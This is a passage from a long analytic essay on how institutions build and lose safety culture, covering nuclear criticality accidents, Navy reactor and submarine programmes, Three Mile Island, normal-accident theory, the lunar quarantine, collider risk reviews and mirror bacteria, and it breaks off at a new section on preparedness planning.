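On 21 August 1945 Harry Daghlian was building a wall of tungsten carbide bricks around a 6.2 kg sphere, with only a security guard for company. McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues (2000), in *A Review of Criticality Accidents*, describe how his instruments warned him that the last brick would be too much. As he pulled it away, it slipped from his hand and fell onto the pile. He received a radiation dose of about 510 rem and died 28 days later. (Around 400 rem kills about half of the people who get no treatment.)

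The laboratory then banned people from doing hazardous experiments alone. Seven people were with Louis Slotin on 21 May 1946 when he lowered a beryllium shell over the same sphere, with one edge resting on the tip of a screwdriver. The shell slipped, and Slotin received about 2,100 rem and died nine days later. The others received between 37 and 360 rem.

Having witnesses did not make Slotin safer. Any of them could have objected to his demonstration, but none had the job of doing so. *Lessons Learned from Early Criticality Accidents* (Malenfant, 1996) reprints a report by one witness, Raemer Schreiber. When Slotin offered to do the demonstration "in about two minutes", Schreiber joked that in that case he would leave, but he stayed because everyone trusted Slotin's judgement. Schreiber defended Slotin against any charge of criminal negligence, partly because the others had agreed to the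 procedure by their silence. Malenfant is harsher and also blames the managers, who had not responded properly to three earlier accidents.

The managers already knew the value of distance. In other experiments in 1945, staff had stood behind a concrete wall and pulled a cord to drop a piece of uranium. But the laboratory's deputy director suspended all assembly by hand only after Slotin's accident. Paxton (1978), in *Thirty Years at Pajarito Canyon Site*, describes the remotely operated facility that replaced it, which opened in 1947 with its control room a quarter of a mile from the experiments. Over the next three decades, operators there accidentally set off eight runaway reactions or stronger bursts than they had planned, but they were far enough away that no one was harmed.

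Factories that processed uranium and plutonium did not have this protection. McLaughlin and colleagues list 22 accidental chain reactions in such plants, in four countries, and identify human error as the dominant cause of each. Six of the seven American accidents happened between 1958 and 1964. The seventh happened in 1978, and the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020) reports none in the United States since. Had the 1958–1964 rate continued, the country would have had about 48 more accidents by 2020.

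Better attitudes probably explain only part of the fall in accidents. Companies hired specialists and wrote down safe limits, but they also replaced wide tanks with narrow ones, in which a chain reaction is much harder to start even when a worker is careless. Soviet plants had replaced more than 95% of their older vessels by 1968.

### Rickover's reactors

Hyman Rickover, a naval engineer, set up the Naval Reactors programme in 1948 to build nuclear engines for warships. The first nuclear submarine, *Nautilus*, sailed under nuclear power in January 1955, so Rickover had about seven years to establish working habits before anyone went to sea with a reactor. He did have some warning of the dangers, since Slotin had died two years before the programme began.

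Rickover held posts in both the Navy, which ran the ships, and the Atomic Energy Commission, which was responsible for reactor research. This put him in charge of a reactor from design to disposal. He personally chose every headquarters engineer and every officer who joined the programme. Bowman (2003), in *Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman*, told Congress that he still did this as Rickover's third successor. Crews follow written procedures exactly, although Bowman wants compliance to be "verbatim-but not blind".

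The director has the final power to stop work. About 50 people report to him directly, and the captains of nuclear ships must also write to him about their reactors. When his engineers disagree, they present both sides to him before he decides. Bowman said they had no fear of reprisal, though a junior engineer might have described this differently.

The advisory panel's 1991 report recommends a separate unit to oversee safety in large organisations. Bowman wanted safety to be everyone's job and distrusted the idea of a safety department that polices everyone else. But he kept a small group of safety analysts, partly to check that his staff were not getting used to hazards.

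By 2003 the programme was running 103 reactors, and its ships had travelled 128 million miles without a reactor accident. If it averaged 100 reactors over 50 years, it accumulated 5,000 reactor-years. By the 3/n rule for trials with no events, the accident rate was then probably below 1 in 1,700 per reactor-year. These are the programme's own figures, but a serious accident on a ship that visits foreign ports would have been hard to hide.

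The US Army also built small reactors, and in January 1961 one of them exploded in Idaho, killing its crew of three, after one of the men lifted the central control rod too far by hand. The reactor should have been designed so that moving a single rod could not cause an explosion. The accident shows that not every military reactor programme of the period matched the Navy's record, though a single accident proves little about the Army's culture.

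### The submarine that sank anyway

The Navy was much less strict about the rest of the ship. On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine *Thresher* sank during deep-diving tests off Cape Cod, and all 129 people aboard died. DVIDS, a US military news service, reports that a seawater pipe had probably failed in the engine room. Rickover's programme was 15 years old by then, but its standards applied to the reactor and not to the seawater pipes.

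The Navy immediately limited how deep its submarines could dive. A court of inquiry made 166 findings of fact and 19 recommendations, according to Navy testimony published by SpaceRef. The Navy used these to create its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE.

SUBSAFE covers only the parts that keep water out of a submarine or help it surface after flooding. For each part, the shipyard must keep evidence of what it is made of, who installed it and how it performed in tests. If the evidence is missing, the Navy does not certify the submarine to dive to its full depth. The manager responsible for cost and schedule cannot waive a technical requirement without the agreement of engineers who work for someone else.

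NAVSEA, the Navy command that builds and maintains ships, counts 16 submarines lost outside combat between the start of the First World War and 1963. It counts only one since then, *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 for unknown reasons. The Navy had not certified *Scorpion* under SUBSAFE.

Most of the 16 were older boats that sank before 1945, so a fairer comparison starts in that year. From 1945 to 1963 the Navy lost three submarines at sea, or one every six years. At that rate it would have lost about ten in the next 60 years, and the chance of losing no more than one would have been about 1 in 2,000. This comparison still favours SUBSAFE somewhat, because one of the three sank after a collision and the Navy later had fewer submarines, but the difference is too large to be luck. Volunteers who studied thousands of pages of released Navy files concluded in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute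 that SUBSAFE could have prevented the loss of *Thresher*.

### Three Mile Island and the weakest plant

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. A light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. They thought the reactor had too much water and cut the emergency supply, and about half of the core melted.

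Little radiation escaped. Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh followed 32,135 people who lived within five miles and found no apparent increase in cancer deaths by 1992, according to the industry newsletter NEI Insight (2000).

In September 1977, 18 months before the accident, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut the water. They realised their mistake in time, and the reactor was at low power. An engineer at the company that had designed both reactors urged it to send out new instructions, but none had reached Three Mile Island by the time of the accident.

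Before the end of 1979, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to share such warnings and inspect one another's plants. According to NEI Insight (1999), the utility executive William Lee said the industry had learned that following regulations did not guarantee safety, and that "we're all held hostage by the performance of the weakest among us".

INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes how the reviews work. About every two years, 15 to 20 specialists visit a plant, some on loan from other utilities. They watch staff at work and in a simulator, and rate the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced safety margin). INPO gives the rating privately to the utility's chief executive.

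INPO cannot order a plant to shut down; only the owner or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, can do that. But INPO can bypass a chief executive and go directly to the board of directors, and the industry's mutual insurer reads its reports. INPO can also suspend a utility's membership, which would make insurance harder to get, though by 2007 it had never needed to. INPO keeps its reports confidential, which probably makes plant staff more candid but also prevents outsiders from checking its work.

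In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63% of its maximum output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 output was above 91%, and most plants had none of these shutdowns. Workers' total radiation doses and the industrial accident rate had both fallen by a factor of seven. INPO does not deserve all the credit, because the regulator had also tightened its rules and owners had good financial reasons to keep their plants running.

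No American power reactor has had a meltdown since Three Mile Island in 1979, in about 4,500 reactor-years of operation. Up to and including that accident, there had been one meltdown in about 700 reactor-years. If that rate had continued, the chance of no meltdown since would be about 1 in 600. However, the rate is based on a single accident. If the true rate had been ten times lower all along, the industry would have had about a 10% chance of a meltdown by 1979 and a better than even chance of none since. The falling number of emergency shutdowns is therefore better evidence of improvement than the absence of meltdowns.

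Davis-Besse had a second narrow escape in 2002. Workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten through more than 15 cm of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving less than a centimetre of lining to hold in the pressure. INPO's regular reviews had not prevented this. The regulator had drafted an order that would have closed the plant for inspection by the end of 2001, but agreed to let it run until February. INPO blamed shortfalls in safety culture at the plant. It wrote its eight principles for a strong safety culture only in 2004, although it says the elements of one had been part of its work since 1979.

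### Can any culture prevent a normal accident?

Three Mile Island also led the American sociologist Charles Perrow to write *Normal Accidents* (1984), which argues that some systems will eventually fail however good their safety culture is. In these systems, small failures can combine in ways that nobody planned for or can quickly understand. The systems are also tightly coupled, meaning that one step follows another so fast that people have little time or slack to intervene.

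| | Predictable interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, railways | Nuclear power stations, chemical plants, space missions |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, research companies |

Perrow expected serious accidents in systems that are complex and tightly coupled. He called them "normal" because they follow from the design, not because they are frequent. He thought no organisation could manage such a system well, because tight coupling calls for strict central control while complexity calls for people on the spot to use their own judgement. He wanted governments to give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

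Perrow also classed recombinant DNA research as a complex, tightly coupled system, but it never caused the epidemics people had feared. His theory concerns how failures spread through a system, and it can't show whether what escapes is dangerous.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, took the opposite approach in the 1980s. They studied what they called high-reliability organisations, including air traffic control and Navy aircraft carriers, which seemed to have far fewer accidents than expected given their hazards. On a carrier's flight deck, officers normally give the orders, but even the most junior sailor can halt a landing after spotting a hazard. This is a practical answer to Perrow's claim that an organisation cannot combine central control with local judgement.

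Both sides have a problem with evidence. The Berkeley group chose organisations to study because of their good records, so they could not tell whether organisations with the same habits sometimes fail. Perrow's followers can describe any system that fails as complex and tightly coupled, and say that any other system has not had its accident yet.

The two sides also disagree about backups. High-reliability researchers value them, while Perrow warns that each one makes the system more complex. Suppose that each of n backups fails a tenth of the time, independently, but also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an accident itself. The total risk is about

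0.1ⁿ + n × 0.0001

which falls from 10% with one backup to 0.05% with four. A fifth makes the total slightly worse. Four good backups are still a great improvement on one, so Perrow's warning does not make the effort pointless. It means that effort has a limit, and the engineers who add a backup need to look for accidents it might cause.

### Sagan's test

In *The limits of safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested the two theories on American nuclear weapons. He expected high-reliability theory to do well because the armed forces had plenty of money, strict discipline and strong reasons to prevent an accidental explosion or war, and they had apparently succeeded.

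Sagan, a political scientist, found many close calls in formerly secret archives. Air Force officers had tampered with missiles so that they could launch them without orders. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, false warnings convinced some radar operators that the United States was under attack. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) recounts that a base in California had an Atlas missile ready for a routine test flight during the crisis. The Air Force put nuclear warheads on other missiles at the base and then launched the test missile anyway, which Soviet observers might have taken for an attack.

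One backup created a new hazard. The Air Force kept a bomber with nuclear weapons flying near its early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so that the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the station. In January 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed a few miles away. If it had hit the station and a weapon had exploded, commanders in the United States would have lost contact with the bomber and the station at the same time, as they expected to in a Soviet attack.

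Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow. He also found that officials had covered up some incidents, which kept other units from learning about them. Borrie's *A Limit to Safety* (2014), a paper for a conference on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons, applies Perrow's theory to the systems that keep these weapons on alert.

The close calls show that discipline and money had not made the system reliable. They are weaker evidence that a disaster was likely, because in each case something stopped it. If ten incidents had each carried a 10% chance of a nuclear explosion or war, the chance of at least one would have been 65%. If each had carried a 1% chance, it would have been about 10%. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. The absence of a war is biased evidence about the risk, because few people would have survived one to study it.

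### Measuring a culture

An organisation trying to strengthen its safety culture before a disaster needs another way to tell whether its efforts are working. The 1991 report proposed looking for visible signs, such as whether managers delay production for safety reasons, and its appendix lists questions to ask. Assessors now usually combine several methods. The IAEA's *Self-assessment of Nuclear Security Culture in Facilities and Activities*, which deals with the related culture of guarding against theft and sabotage, covers surveys, interviews, document reviews and observation.

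Each method has weaknesses. Staff may give the answers their managers want. They may also be unaware of their own habits, since culture often affects behaviour unconsciously, according to an IAEA adviser quoted in World Nuclear News' *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture*. Visiting peers can notice such habits, but staff know they are coming. Assessors also disagree about what they are measuring. *What is safety culture?*, by Britain's rail safety body RSSB, lists several competing definitions, from "the way we do things around here" to "a safety ethic".

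Near-miss reports are useful because near misses are much more common than disasters. But, as with Canada's laboratory figures, a rise in reports may only mean that staff have become more willing to report. A fall may be worse news than a rise, because staff may be hiding problems. McLaughlin and colleagues describe at least one fatal accident in which a supervisor improvised a repair because he was anxious to correct a problem before management discovered it. They recommend rules that encourage people to report their own mistakes.

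Researchers have tested whether survey scores predict accidents, mostly in ordinary workplaces. Sharon Clarke, a British psychologist, combined many studies in 2006 and found a correlation of about −0.22 between safety scores and accidents. At that correlation, roughly 61% of workplaces in the lower-scoring half would have more accidents than the median, compared with 39% in the higher-scoring half. Survey scores are therefore useful for deciding where to look first, but not for certifying that a plant is safe.

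The scores may also reflect past accidents. In 2010, Jeremy Beus and colleagues found that injuries predicted later scores slightly better than scores predicted later injuries. Stephanie Morrow and colleagues studied nuclear power using a survey of 2,876 workers at 63 American sites. Sites with better scores had better safety performance at the time, but the link to later performance was less clear.

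All these studies count fairly common events, because meltdowns are too rare to test a score against. Good results on common accidents can be misleading, because preventing falls, for example, takes different precautions from preventing oil well blowouts. Managers visiting the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in April 2010 congratulated the crew on seven years without a serious injury on the same day that the rig exploded and killed 11 people.

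### How a culture starts, and how it fades

Rickover's case shows that an organisation can establish a strong safety culture before its first disaster, but he had unusual advantages. The Navy was his only customer, and it was willing to pay for caution. His programme controlled the design of the reactors and trained their operators. The danger was plain to everyone involved, since a submarine crew lives a few metres from its reactor.

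The power companies knew as much about radiation but lacked the rest. Dozens of them ran reactors, with different designs and managers, and each could assume that a rival's problems did not concern it. Creating INPO required no knowledge that Three Mile Island had revealed. The utilities could have begun sharing reports and inspecting one another's plants in 1977, when the valve stuck at Davis-Besse, but they had no reason to let competitors criticise them until the accident.

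Los Alamos had a better chance than the utilities to act early. It was a single laboratory, its staff understood the danger, and its managers had already used remote operation. The managers still allowed assembly by hand until a second man received a fatal dose, because the work was urgent and doing it by hand had usually caused no harm.

That kind of experience also weakens a safety culture. Suppose a shortcut has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster each time someone takes it. A team that takes it 100 times has a 90% chance of seeing nothing go wrong, and will probably conclude that the rule was too strict. This happened twice at NASA. It lost the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 after earlier flights had returned with damaged seals, and reformed its safety organisation. In 2003 it lost *Columbia* to a piece of falling insulating foam, after foam had hit shuttles for years without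 destroying one. The House Science Committee (2003) then held a hearing on NASA's management, at which Bowman and a submarine safety official explained how their own programmes worked.

The Navy has tried several ways to prevent this decline. When Rickover retired in 1982, President Reagan signed an order preserving the powers of the post, and Congress later made them law. The director serves for eight years, long enough to deal with the consequences of his own decisions. SUBSAFE relies more on memory, which is harder to preserve. *USS Thresher Lest We Forget*, a history that Bob Schultz and other Navy staff compiled, gathers the recollections of people who built the programme, because few who served in 1963 remain and many of today's staff were born later.

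## What did institutions do when nobody knew whether the hazard was real?

The US Navy knew that submarines could sink. In four other cases, scientists feared a catastrophe that had never happened and might have been physically impossible, so they had no accidents to study and had to rely on argument. They worried that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, that astronauts would bring back germs from the Moon, that a particle collider would destroy the Earth and, most recently, that someone would build bacteria out of mirror-image molecules.

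The first three disasters did not happen, but that is little evidence of how well anyone prepared, because careless precautions work as well as careful ones when the hazard does not exist.

### Could an atomic bomb set fire to the air?

In the summer of 1942, a few physicists met in Berkeley to work on the design of an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, suggested that the heat of the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion releases energy, which might heat the neighbouring air and fuse more nitrogen, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Hans Bethe soon found reasons why this would not happen, but Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, took the question to Arthur Compton, one of the project's directors. Compton later called burning the atmosphere the "ultimate catastrophe" and said it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk it (quoted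 in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*).

Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument in a Los Alamos report of August 1946, a year after the first nuclear test. The wartime reasoning was probably similar. A nuclear fire can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. In very hot air, the nuclei pass energy to electrons, which give it off as radiation, and most of the radiation escapes because air is transparent. The three physicists therefore calculated a ratio:

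safety factor = energy lost / energy gained

If the factor, the ratio of energy lost to energy gained, is above 1, the fire goes out. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the report assumed that they react almost every time they touch, which exaggerates the danger. Even under that assumption, losses exceeded gains at every temperature.

However, the margin shrank as the air got hotter, falling to about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees, thousands of times hotter than the centre of the Sun. No bomb of the time could have heated enough air to that temperature. By the report's figures, that would have taken more than 1,000 tonnes of bomb material used with perfect efficiency, whereas the first bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium. In such a large fireball, the radiation would also collide with electrons and carry away still more energy.

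The report allowed for a distant chance that "some other less simple mode of burning" might keep going, and called for further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. Teller had told Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, when physicists were extrapolating further from what they knew. A 1979 study from the Livermore weapons laboratory resolved most of the doubt, concluding that neither the air nor the oceans could burn in this way under any circumstances.

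No outsider could have stopped the 1945 test, because the project was secret. The physicists building the bomb raised the problem, judged the answer and accepted whatever risk remained themselves. In March 1946 Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist, warned in a letter that a planned underwater test might set off fusion in the sea. He admitted he knew little nuclear physics, but thought it weak reasoning to run even a slight risk of such a disaster. The letter reached General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, but there is no sign that it changed anything. The Los Alamos report, which dealt with air and not seawater, came out about three weeks after the underwater test.

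### A quarantine with holes in it

Officials discussed the fear of germs from the Moon more openly. In July 1964 the Space Science Board, which advised NASA, brought together officials from the health, agriculture and wildlife agencies. They could not rule out life on the Moon, so they recommended isolating returning astronauts for at least three weeks and examining the Moon rocks behind strict biological barriers.

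The National Research Council's *The Quarantine and Certification of Martian Samples* (2002) gives a history of what followed. NASA had already been planning a building in Houston to keep the rocks clean, and now the building also had to keep germs in. These aims conflicted because air should flow out of the laboratory to protect the rocks, but into it to protect the public. The biologists argued for inward flow and won.

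A committee from several government departments began overseeing the quarantine in January 1966, and the Lunar Receiving Laboratory opened in June 1967. The plan was for staff to expose plants, eggs and animals to 1.2 kg of Moon material, about 5% of the expected collection, and watch for disease.

The trip home was the weak point in NASA's quarantine plan. NASA had intended to lift the capsule onto an aircraft carrier and connect it to a containment unit before anyone opened the hatch. In October 1966 it discovered that no carrier had a crane rated to lift the capsule in high seas with the crew inside, so the astronauts would have to climb out in the ocean. The committee accepted this because filters would clean the capsule's air on the way back and the men would wear isolation suits, but it paid too little attention to loose Moon dust.

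When the committee returned to the question in April 1968, NASA was already committed to its plan. The committee also learned that the capsule would release air into the atmosphere as it came down. NASA decided that a 30-pound (14 kg) filter for that air would be too heavy, though it expected to bring back about 24 kg of rock.

The filter alone would not have helped much, because the vent and the hatch were separate exits and not two barriers in a row. Suppose that microbes had a 50% chance of escaping through the vent and a 90% chance of escaping through the hatch. The chance of at least one escape would be

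1 − (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.95

or 95%, and a perfect filter on the vent would only have lowered it to 90%.

The laboratory had problems too. Government advisers found it far from ready in February 1969. Technical staff thought a rehearsal in June went as badly as the one in March, but the temporary director declared it a success and certified the building. After Apollo 11 landed on 24 July, gloves tore and equipment leaked. Moon material reached 24 workers, who had to go into quarantine. The rules also allowed staff to break quarantine in a medical emergency, so an astronaut who fell gravely ill might have gone to an ordinary hospital, even if a Moon germ was the cause.

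The National Research Council judged the quarantine a failure. If the samples had contained lethal microbes, they would have infected the Earth in two places, the Pacific Ocean and Houston. Many of the laboratory's scientists were sure that the Moon was sterile and knew that the capsule had already been opened at sea. They therefore saw little point in strict rules and left many breaches unreported. The council was less critical of NASA's managers, who had accepted the need for a quarantine as soon as experts raised it but had orders to reach the Moon by the end of the decade.

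Dagomar Degroot, a historian at Georgetown University, found in the archives that NASA officials knew the quarantine would probably not protect the Earth from a dangerous organism, yet told the public that it would (*One Small Step for Man, One Giant Leap for Moon Microbes?*, 2023). According to a report on his work in the Deccan Herald, the experts at the 1964 conference had expected containment to fail eventually and hoped only to slow the microbes down until scientists could develop a countermeasure. Degroot concludes that the quarantine "looked like a success" only because it was never needed.

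NASA's poor engineering under a deadline is easier to excuse than its false reassurance. If it had described the flaws honestly, Congress could have decided whether to accept the risk or pay for a delay.

The committee did have some power as an outsider, because NASA's own rules said that the regulatory agencies' requirements had to be met before anyone released the astronauts or samples. But that power applied at the end of the quarantine, weeks after the capsule had vented its air. Scientific American reports that by the last Apollo missions, scientists had found the Moon lifeless and NASA no longer isolated returning crews.

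### Could a collider destroy the Earth?

In July 1999 *Scientific American* printed a letter from a reader, Walter Wagner, who feared that a collider nearing completion at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island might create a black hole. Frank Wilczek, a physicist at Princeton, replied that this was not credible, but that the machine might produce strangelets. These are hypothetical lumps of matter that contain a type of quark missing from ordinary atoms. In the worst case, a strangelet would convert everything it touched until the Earth became a dense ball about 100 metres across.

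Wilczek called that disaster "not plausible", but newspapers took up the story. Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger before the end of the month (Johnson 2009, *The Black Hole Case*).

The result was Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. (RHIC is the collider's name.) The reviewers considered black holes, strangelets and the possibility that a collision might tip empty space into a more stable state, which would spread through the universe at the speed of light. For strangelets to be dangerous, four things had to be true:

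- strange matter is stable in bulk
- small lumps of it last long enough to matter
- the collider can make such a lump
- the lump has a negative charge, so that it attracts atomic nuclei.

The reviewers thought each of these unlikely.

They also had evidence from nature. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and they have been striking the Moon for billions of years. The reviewers estimated that about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei had taken place on its surface, compared with 2 × 10¹¹ collisions between gold nuclei over the collider's planned ten years. The Moon is still there. By the 3/n rule for trials without a bad event, the risk over the collider's lifetime would be below

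(3 / 10²⁸) × (2 × 10¹¹) = 6 × 10⁻¹⁷

or about 1 in 17 million billion.

That does not settle the matter, because the Moon's collisions differ from the collider's. Iron nuclei are smaller than gold nuclei, and most of the collisions in that count had less energy. Anything created when a cosmic ray hits the Moon also keeps moving fast and may break up, whereas two beams that meet head-on can leave a strangelet almost at rest.

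Three theorists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, tried to avoid this problem in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*. They considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Some of the resulting strangelets would be slow enough to drift into new stars and blow them up, but astronomers see only a few exploding stars per galaxy every thousand years. From this they derived an upper limit on the risk of about 2 in a billion per year. Jaffe and colleagues report that this argument could fail too, because a strangelet that decayed after a tiny fraction of a second would never reach a star but might last long enough to do harm on Earth.

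The reviewers accepted that no such limit would hold under sufficiently odd physical assumptions. They relied mainly on theory and saw no reason to delay the collider, which began running in 2000. Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist, did not dispute the theoretical arguments, but in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent, 2000) he noted that the reviewers had openly declined, in a later version of the review, to say what level of risk would be acceptable.

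Somebody needed to answer the question that the reviewers declined. The CERN theorists had written that it was safe to run the collider for 500 million years. But if the risk were really 2 in a billion per year, 500 million years is the average time until it destroyed the Earth. Over the planned ten years, with 6 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths would be

(2 × 10⁻⁹) × 10 × (6 × 10⁹) = 120

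The theorists believed that the true risk was far below their upper limit. Still, few governments would license a factory based on a study that showed only that expected deaths would not exceed 120, and in this case nobody needed a licence.

CERN's Large Hadron Collider, which started up in 2008, revived the fear that a collider could create dangerous black holes. That year Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published an analysis with three arguments against the danger. Established theory implies that tiny black holes evaporate at once. If they don't, those that cosmic rays create should usually carry an electric charge, which would stop them inside the Earth, so dangerous ones would already have damaged it. If black holes are both stable and uncharged, any that could destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see.

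Mangano worked at CERN, and he told a conference in the same year that most of CERN's member governments were waiting for a chance to close it. This gave him a strong interest in the answer. That doesn't make the physics wrong, and few people without such an interest could have done the calculation. Francesco Calogero, an Italian physicist, had complained in 2000 that many colleagues cared more about the public relations of collider safety than about stating the facts objectively.

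Wagner and another outsider tried to stop CERN's collider by suing the US government, which had helped pay for it. In 2008 a federal judge in Hawaii dismissed the case because the court lacked jurisdiction, but said that the debate concerned "more than just the physicists". CERN itself has legal immunity in Switzerland and France, where the collider is. Johnson suggests that judges who cannot assess the physics could instead look for signs of bias, carelessness or faulty work among the people vouching for the collider's safety.

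### When the safety argument is wrong

The collider reviews relied on a flawed argument, and no one noticed for years. Brookhaven had been running its collider for five years when, in 2005, the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Even if planets were often destroyed in this way, anyone looking at the record would be on one that had survived. Their new estimate avoided this problem and still put the risk at less than 1 in a trillion per year.

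Ord and colleagues used this case to show how to allow for such mistakes. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. P(X | A) means the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X | A). Suppose that this is one in a billion, that the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that the risk would then be one in a thousand. The total is

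(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

or about one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the second term.

The result depends heavily on the two numbers that the report leaves out:

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
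| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

As evidence of how often arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if they all received the scrutiny that leading journals do. Physicists may make fewer mistakes, but the CERN theorists' paper had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%. Mistakes also happen when the stakes are high. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test expected at most 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) suggests that judges should assume that the safety assessment of CERN's collider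 has a chance of error as high as 1 in 10 or 1 in 100.

The risk if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate, and this is the weakest part of the method. An error in the cosmic-ray argument would remove a reason for confidence without making strangelets any more likely to exist. Jaffe and colleagues similarly said that the ways of escaping their limits did not make a disaster at Brookhaven more likely. Someone who agrees will choose a low figure like the one in the table's last row, where the correction disappears. But that figure depends on theories of strange matter, which may also be wrong.

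Ord and colleagues calculated that if people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from CERN's collider, and the chance of a flaw in the safety argument was only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They argued that nobody had justified a figure that low, and wanted specialists from outside physics to help assess it. Critics replied that the same reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since no one can prove that to be harmless. Ord and colleagues answered that there is no known way for a pencil to destroy the world, so dropping it seems no riskier than holding on to it. Physicists had, however, described possible ways for a collider to do so.

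The best remedy is a second argument that does not depend on the first. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. With the other figures unchanged, the total risk drops from one in a million to about two in a billion. Giddings and Mangano's three layers work this way. The gain is smaller if the arguments share an assumption or if the same few colleagues checked them all.

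### Mirror organisms

Many of the molecules of life come in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands. All known organisms use one form to build their proteins and one to build their DNA. A mirror organism, which nobody has made, would use the opposite forms throughout.

In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to fight off a mirror bacterium. The viruses and other predators that keep natural bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. If it could find enough food, it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. The scientists thought such an organism was at least a decade away. They asked funders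 not to support attempts to create one unless new evidence showed that it would be safe, but wanted research on individual mirror molecules to continue.

One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up. As with recombinant DNA in the 1970s, people close to the work raised the alarm, but this time they did so long before anyone could do the experiment. Scientists and policy specialists discussed the problem at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025.

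The first national restriction came in July 2026, when the U.S. government included the "creation of mirror organisms" in its ban on funding dangerous gain-of-function research. The phrase appears in a footnote, and the policy does not define it. Officials must review the policy at least every four years, so the restriction could be removed before anyone is able to create a mirror organism. According to a *Science* news report that 虎嗅网 published in translation, no government had banned the work by law, and scientists disagreed about whether a ban was premature.

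There is a reasonable case for waiting. The danger is theoretical, and a broad ban could discourage useful chemistry. Mirror molecules, for example, are attractive as long-lasting drugs because enzymes in the body are poor at breaking them down. If no one can build a mirror bacterium for ten years, a ban on building one would prevent nothing before then.

But a narrow ban also sacrifices very little, for the same reason. Suppose it loses 1 unit of research value a year for ten years, and a mirror-organism disaster would destroy a million units. By the break-even test for delays, the ban is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 10 in a million, or 0.001 percentage points. Waiting could make a later ban harder to impose, because by then laboratories would have staff, grants and perhaps patents that depended on the work.

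The warning may be mistaken, just as a safety argument may be, but doubt about a warning changes the estimated risk much less. Suppose the signatories' argument implies a 50% chance of catastrophe if a mirror bacterium escaped, but there is a one-in-three chance that they are wrong and the bacterium would be harmless. The risk is then about 33%, which is still far too high to accept. Critics would need to show that the danger is remote, and they cannot do that just by raising doubts about parts of the argument.

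The harder disagreement is over how close research should come to making a complete organism. A laboratory that makes one mirror protein is no threat, but one that assembles most of the parts of a mirror cell makes it easier for someone else to finish the job. The American footnote covers only the creation of organisms, not their parts. The guidance that the funding agencies still have to issue could specify where research should stop.

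## Do emergency plans and rehearsals work when the crisis comes?

Preparedness planning means making plans, building stockpiles, assigning roles and rehearsing before an emergency, to limit the damage from disasters that nobody can rule out. COVID-19 was its hardest test in a century, because almost every country faced the same new virus within a few months. The United States and Britain, the two highest-ranked countries in a 2019 index of preparedness, both suffered very large numbers of deaths.

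### What a plan contains

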